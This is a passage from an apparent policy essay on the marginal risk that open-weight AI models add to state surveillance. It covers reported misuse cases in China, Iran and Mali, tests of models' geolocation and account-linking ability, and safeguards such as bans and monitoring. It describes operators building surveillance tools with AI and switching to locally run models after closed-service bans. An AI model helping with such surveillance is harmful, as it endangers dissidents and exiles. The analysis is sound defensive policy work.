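OpenAI also used a fixed standard, its "High" risk threshold. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below that threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. A series of small improvements will eventually cross a fixed threshold, even if no single release looks important. But the assessment covered only those two fields and set no threshold for surveillance.

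The obvious defense of OpenAI's comparison is that withholding one model achieves little when people can download others that are just as good. Seger and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "counterfactual possession," which holds that publishing something matters less if an attacker would probably have obtained it anyway. The argument is sound for a single release, since an agency that could not download gpt-oss in August 2025 could have used DeepSeek or another open-weight model instead.

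It does not settle whether governments should restrict open-weight models as a class, because every developer can make the same argument about everyone else's models. A government considering such a rule should compare the current world with one in which no developer had published weights of that quality. The difference may still be small for surveillance by the Chinese state, because companies such as Baidu and iFlyTek would remain. But it could be most of the saving in the screening example for a local police force whose only alternative is to hire readers.

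## What open models add to state surveillance, and what could limit it

At the framework's fourth step, an analyst needs evidence that a government or its contractor used an open-weight model for surveillance, and that the model let it do something it could not otherwise have done or afforded. Evidence of use has become fairly easy to find since 2025, but evidence of added capability is still rare.

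### Documented cases

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were promoting the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to their sales material, this tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, and looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify their description of the tool.

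One account asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to the tool. The code referred most often to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, running through Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code.

If the code ran as written, Llama let the operators analyse posts without an American company watching. That was an advantage over ChatGPT, but less of one over Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which the same account's code for analysing malware already referred to. Older software could have searched for posts that mentioned a protest, a city and a date. A language model should be better at recognising paraphrases and irony, but nobody outside the operation knows how much this improved the results. The operators also relied on a closed model to fix the code.

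In reports to superiors, the Chinese police-linked user who planned the Takaichi campaign described a much larger effort that systematically used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. The provincial experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, which OpenAI could not confirm, supposedly also included YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in images. Such experiments don't show that the police had a working system, and Chinese police already had computer vision. They could have used a domestic supplier for the language models, so the gain from open weights was probably in cost and speed.

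Other users wanted help writing documents for surveillance projects. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one who asked for project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected to Uyghurs were travelling. OpenAI does not know whether any agency used either system. The second system would mostly match names between databases, which ordinary software can do.

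The clearest cases outside China involve a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to write a platform that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks and compile dossiers on targets. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

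Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Malian government then ran its platform locally with other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

The Mali case is the best available evidence that open-weight models add risk compared with a closed service, because the operation continued after the ban. The evidence is still incomplete. Axios does not name the replacement models. They were probably open-weight, since a government usually has to download someone else's model to run it locally, but a vendor could have installed a private one. Claude had also already done the engineering. Without a downloadable model, Mali might have hired analysts or bought a commercial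 product. In June 2026, Anthropic banned another account that was building such a product, apparently for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company.

### How well open models find people

Controlled tests can measure capability directly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared Claude models with Chinese open-weight models on tasks that intelligence analysts do. In one test, the models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person. The 200 tasks used simulated posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the simulated people were more careful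 to hide their identities.

Two other tests used real data. In the first, the models estimated where someone took a photograph, without seeing its location tag. In the second, they estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived, using a week of their posts, and could also search the web. The table shows each model's median error, so half of its guesses were closer than this.

| Model | Photographs | Posts |
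|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 37 km | 20.1 km |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 181 km | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 384 km | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26.4 km |

On photographs, the best closed model was far ahead. On posts, an agency that could no longer use any Claude model and switched to Kimi K3 would lose about six kilometres of accuracy. Its guesses would still only be accurate enough to find the right metropolitan area. Together, the six models in the test placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, and most of those users had named a street, a venue or a university building.

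These tests compare open models with closed ones more than with older methods. The researchers used results from players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr as a rough human baseline for photographs, but they had no human analysts link accounts or locate Twitter users. They estimated that a person would need about two and a half hours to read a typical account-linking case; Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in 11 minutes. Anthropic argues that the cost of this labour has protected people more than secrecy has, because much of the data needed to find them is already online or for sale. If so, cheap analysis could expose people whom no agency would previously have paid an analyst to look for. But Klein told Axios that his impression from the actual cases was that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

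The simulated posts contained artificial phrasing, so the account-linking scores may not apply to real people. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a public dispute over open models between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, with a lot of money at stake. Still, Anthropic's models performed best on most of these surveillance tasks, which is not a flattering result for the company.

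### Closed access as a defense

People already disagreed in 2024 about whether closed access protects anyone. OpenAI told the NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It said the disruption would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

NTIA drew a different lesson in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report. The hackers had used closed models, which suggested to the agency that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. It accepted that American developers cannot tell when or how foreign governments use downloaded models for military and intelligence research. But it called the marginal risk in that field "unknown", and expected the balance between using open models and doing domestic research to vary by country.

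The two arguments are compatible, because OpenAI described what a company can do once an attacker has chosen its model, while the NTIA asked which model the attacker would choose. In early 2024, GPT-4's lead over open models gave hackers a good reason to use it despite the monitoring. That reason is weaker now that open models trail by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor*. Yet people working for Chinese, Iranian and Malian authorities were still using ChatGPT or Claude in 2025 and 2026, as the NTIA would have predicted.

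These cases cannot show how often governments prefer closed models, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's records leave out any agency that used local models from the start.

Closed access gives some protection. In a case OpenAI reported in June 2026, a user whose language suggested a link to Chinese public security asked ChatGPT to design a system that would scrape posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. Anthropic caught the apparent S2T project before it was operational, but in Mali the consultant had already built the platform. A request to fix code can look innocent, but a company that sees an account's whole history is more likely to recognise what the code is for. The company can also tell the public what it finds. Qianyue is publicly known only because the tool's promoters used ChatGPT.

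In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), researchers at the digital surveillance watchdog Citizen Lab, call on AI companies to do more about misuse. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they asked companies to disclose misuse and notify those affected, detect and refuse harmful requests, and preserve evidence. Most of these measures require the company to see how people use its model. When a police force runs a model locally, the developer has no logs to preserve and does not know whom to warn.

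### The burden of proof

One could object that the framework requires evidence where it is hardest to get. When people run an open-weight model locally, the developer has no records of its use, so even serious harm might produce little proof that the model contributed. If critics have to show marginal risk before a government will act, this lack of records favors release.

The objection is partly right, but outsiders can still learn about some local use. Ryan and colleagues found DeepSeek in Chinese policing through public announcements and procurement records. Agencies can also expose their systems by mistake. A newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) describes a New York Times report on an unsecured police dashboard, apparently built for officials in Zhangjiakou, with nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners. It combined passport details, phone numbers and financial data with footage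 from face-recognition cameras. A similar leak could reveal which language models an agency uses. Capability tests like Anthropic's don't require access to any agency. None of these sources can easily show how the agency would have managed without the model.

The usual reply to the objection is that restrictions would certainly do harm, while their benefits are speculative. A ban on publishing weights would immediately affect researchers, businesses and anyone who needs a private model, but it might do little to limit surveillance if developers in other countries kept publishing.

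A restriction that has a probability *p* of preventing harm *H*, but imposes a loss *C* on society, is worth having if *pH* > *C*. Requiring proof of harm first means waiting until *p* is close to 1, which is too strict if *H* is much larger than *C*. But a large *H* does not justify a restriction that other countries' releases would defeat, because *p* would then be close to zero. Waiting for evidence is also risky, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Nobody has good estimates of *p*, *H* or *C* for state surveillance.

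In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues answered related criticisms from readers. They said that "marginal" meant additional, not small, and agreed that developers and policymakers should assess the risk proactively. They acknowledged that open models are hard to monitor, but thought it was just as necessary to assess each misuse vector. This answers the charge that they treat missing evidence as proof of safety, but it doesn't settle who has to produce the evidence before a release. Developers could reasonably produce some of it by testing their models on surveillance tasks, as OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity.

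### Defenses that remain after release

Once the weights are public, defenders can still try to limit the other things a surveillance agency needs, such as computing power. The NTIA warned that open weights could help countries get around American controls on chip exports, because they would need fewer chips to obtain a strong model. They would still need chips to run it, and how many depends on its size. Compressed to four bits each, the roughly eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes at the same compression. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Chip controls might keep a small police force from using the best models at scale, but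 they won't stop a tool like Qianyue.

Agencies also need data. To watch exiles, a government usually has to collect posts from foreign platforms, which can block automated scraping, limit bulk access and close fake accounts. These measures make it harder to search millions of posts for unknown critics. They offer much less protection to people the government has already identified, because an official can read 39 public accounts by hand.

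A government can often order companies in its own country to hand over the data. Mali's platform drew on data from the country's mobile operators, and the proposed Uyghur warning system would have used police records and travel bookings. Encrypted messaging still helps because it stops a mobile operator from reading messages, but the operator can locate the phone.

Export controls on surveillance technology are also limited, because China, the largest exporter in the trade data that Beraja and colleagues collected, has little reason to join Western restrictions. And if one consultant with an AI model can do the work of an engineering team, as the Malian case suggests, a government that cannot buy surveillance software abroad may be able to write its own. Controls on physical equipment, such as cameras and interception hardware, should be more effective, since a language model cannot manufacture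 it.

These defenses are more promising for exiles than for people living under the government that is watching them. Exiles can benefit from foreign platforms, courts and police, while dissidents at home may have little protection beyond encryption and caution.

### What dissidents gain

The framework does not weigh the benefits of open models, including their benefit to people whom state surveillance threatens. Alex Gladstein, who works with HRF, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026) that dissidents need models they can run privately. An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude gives a company records of the plan, which a government might demand or a spy might steal. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments.

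Gladstein has helped train activists to use AI. His examples of what they have built include apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for organising protests more securely. These examples come from an advocate and don't measure the overall benefit. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need, which are AI assistants that carry out tasks on their own.

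Running a model on a laptop is a better option. HRF reports that Meta has released Muse Glimmer and Nvidia has released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both open-weight models designed to run agents on personal computers. For Kimi K3, which needs expensive hardware, HRF suggests services such as Tinfoil, which runs the model inside a protected part of its servers and says that it cannot read users' prompts. Users have to trust that this protection works, and a Chinese model may still repeat official propaganda. But Tinfoil can offer Kimi K3 this way only because its developer, Moonshot, published the weights.

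Webster doubts that any of this threatens the Chinese government. People in China have to pass identity checks to get online and to use platforms with large audiences, so the authorities could probably trace an attempt to mobilise. A private model can help dissidents write a leaflet but not distribute it safely. Propagandists also struggle with distribution, but dissidents face much worse consequences if they are caught.

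Still, the comparison with a baseline also applies to benefits. A Chinese ministry that loses access to open-weight models can buy from Baidu, but a dissident there has no equivalent supplier of private AI. Open weights may therefore add little to what the Chinese state can do and more to what its critics can do, though the state remains vastly stronger. In a country like Mali, where the government has fewer alternatives, both effects could be large. Elizabeth Seger, who was lead author on the 2023 paper that warned about population surveillance, now makes a related case for openness. According to *Media Monitor*, she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power.

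### Assumptions behind an estimate

The framework's last step is to identify which assumptions could change the verdict. For state surveillance, one is how reliably closed services refuse surveillance work. If government contractors can use Claude for months before Anthropic notices, open weights add less than they would if every closed service refused those contractors immediately. Better safeguards on closed models would therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones, even as total surveillance fell.

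An estimate must also make assumptions about what officers do with the results. Anthropic describes a religious affairs intelligence unit in China that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. These investigations add to repression only if somebody acts on them. Mistakes in them could waste officers' time or lead to the arrest of people who had done nothing to attract attention. Hardware prices matter too, because cheaper chips would let local police forces, and eventually dissidents, run today's largest open models.

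The supply of new open models is also uncertain. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control, and notes that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Existing copies would then fall further behind closed models each year. Chinese police could presumably still get the newest models from domestic companies, so foreign agencies and dissidents would lose the most.
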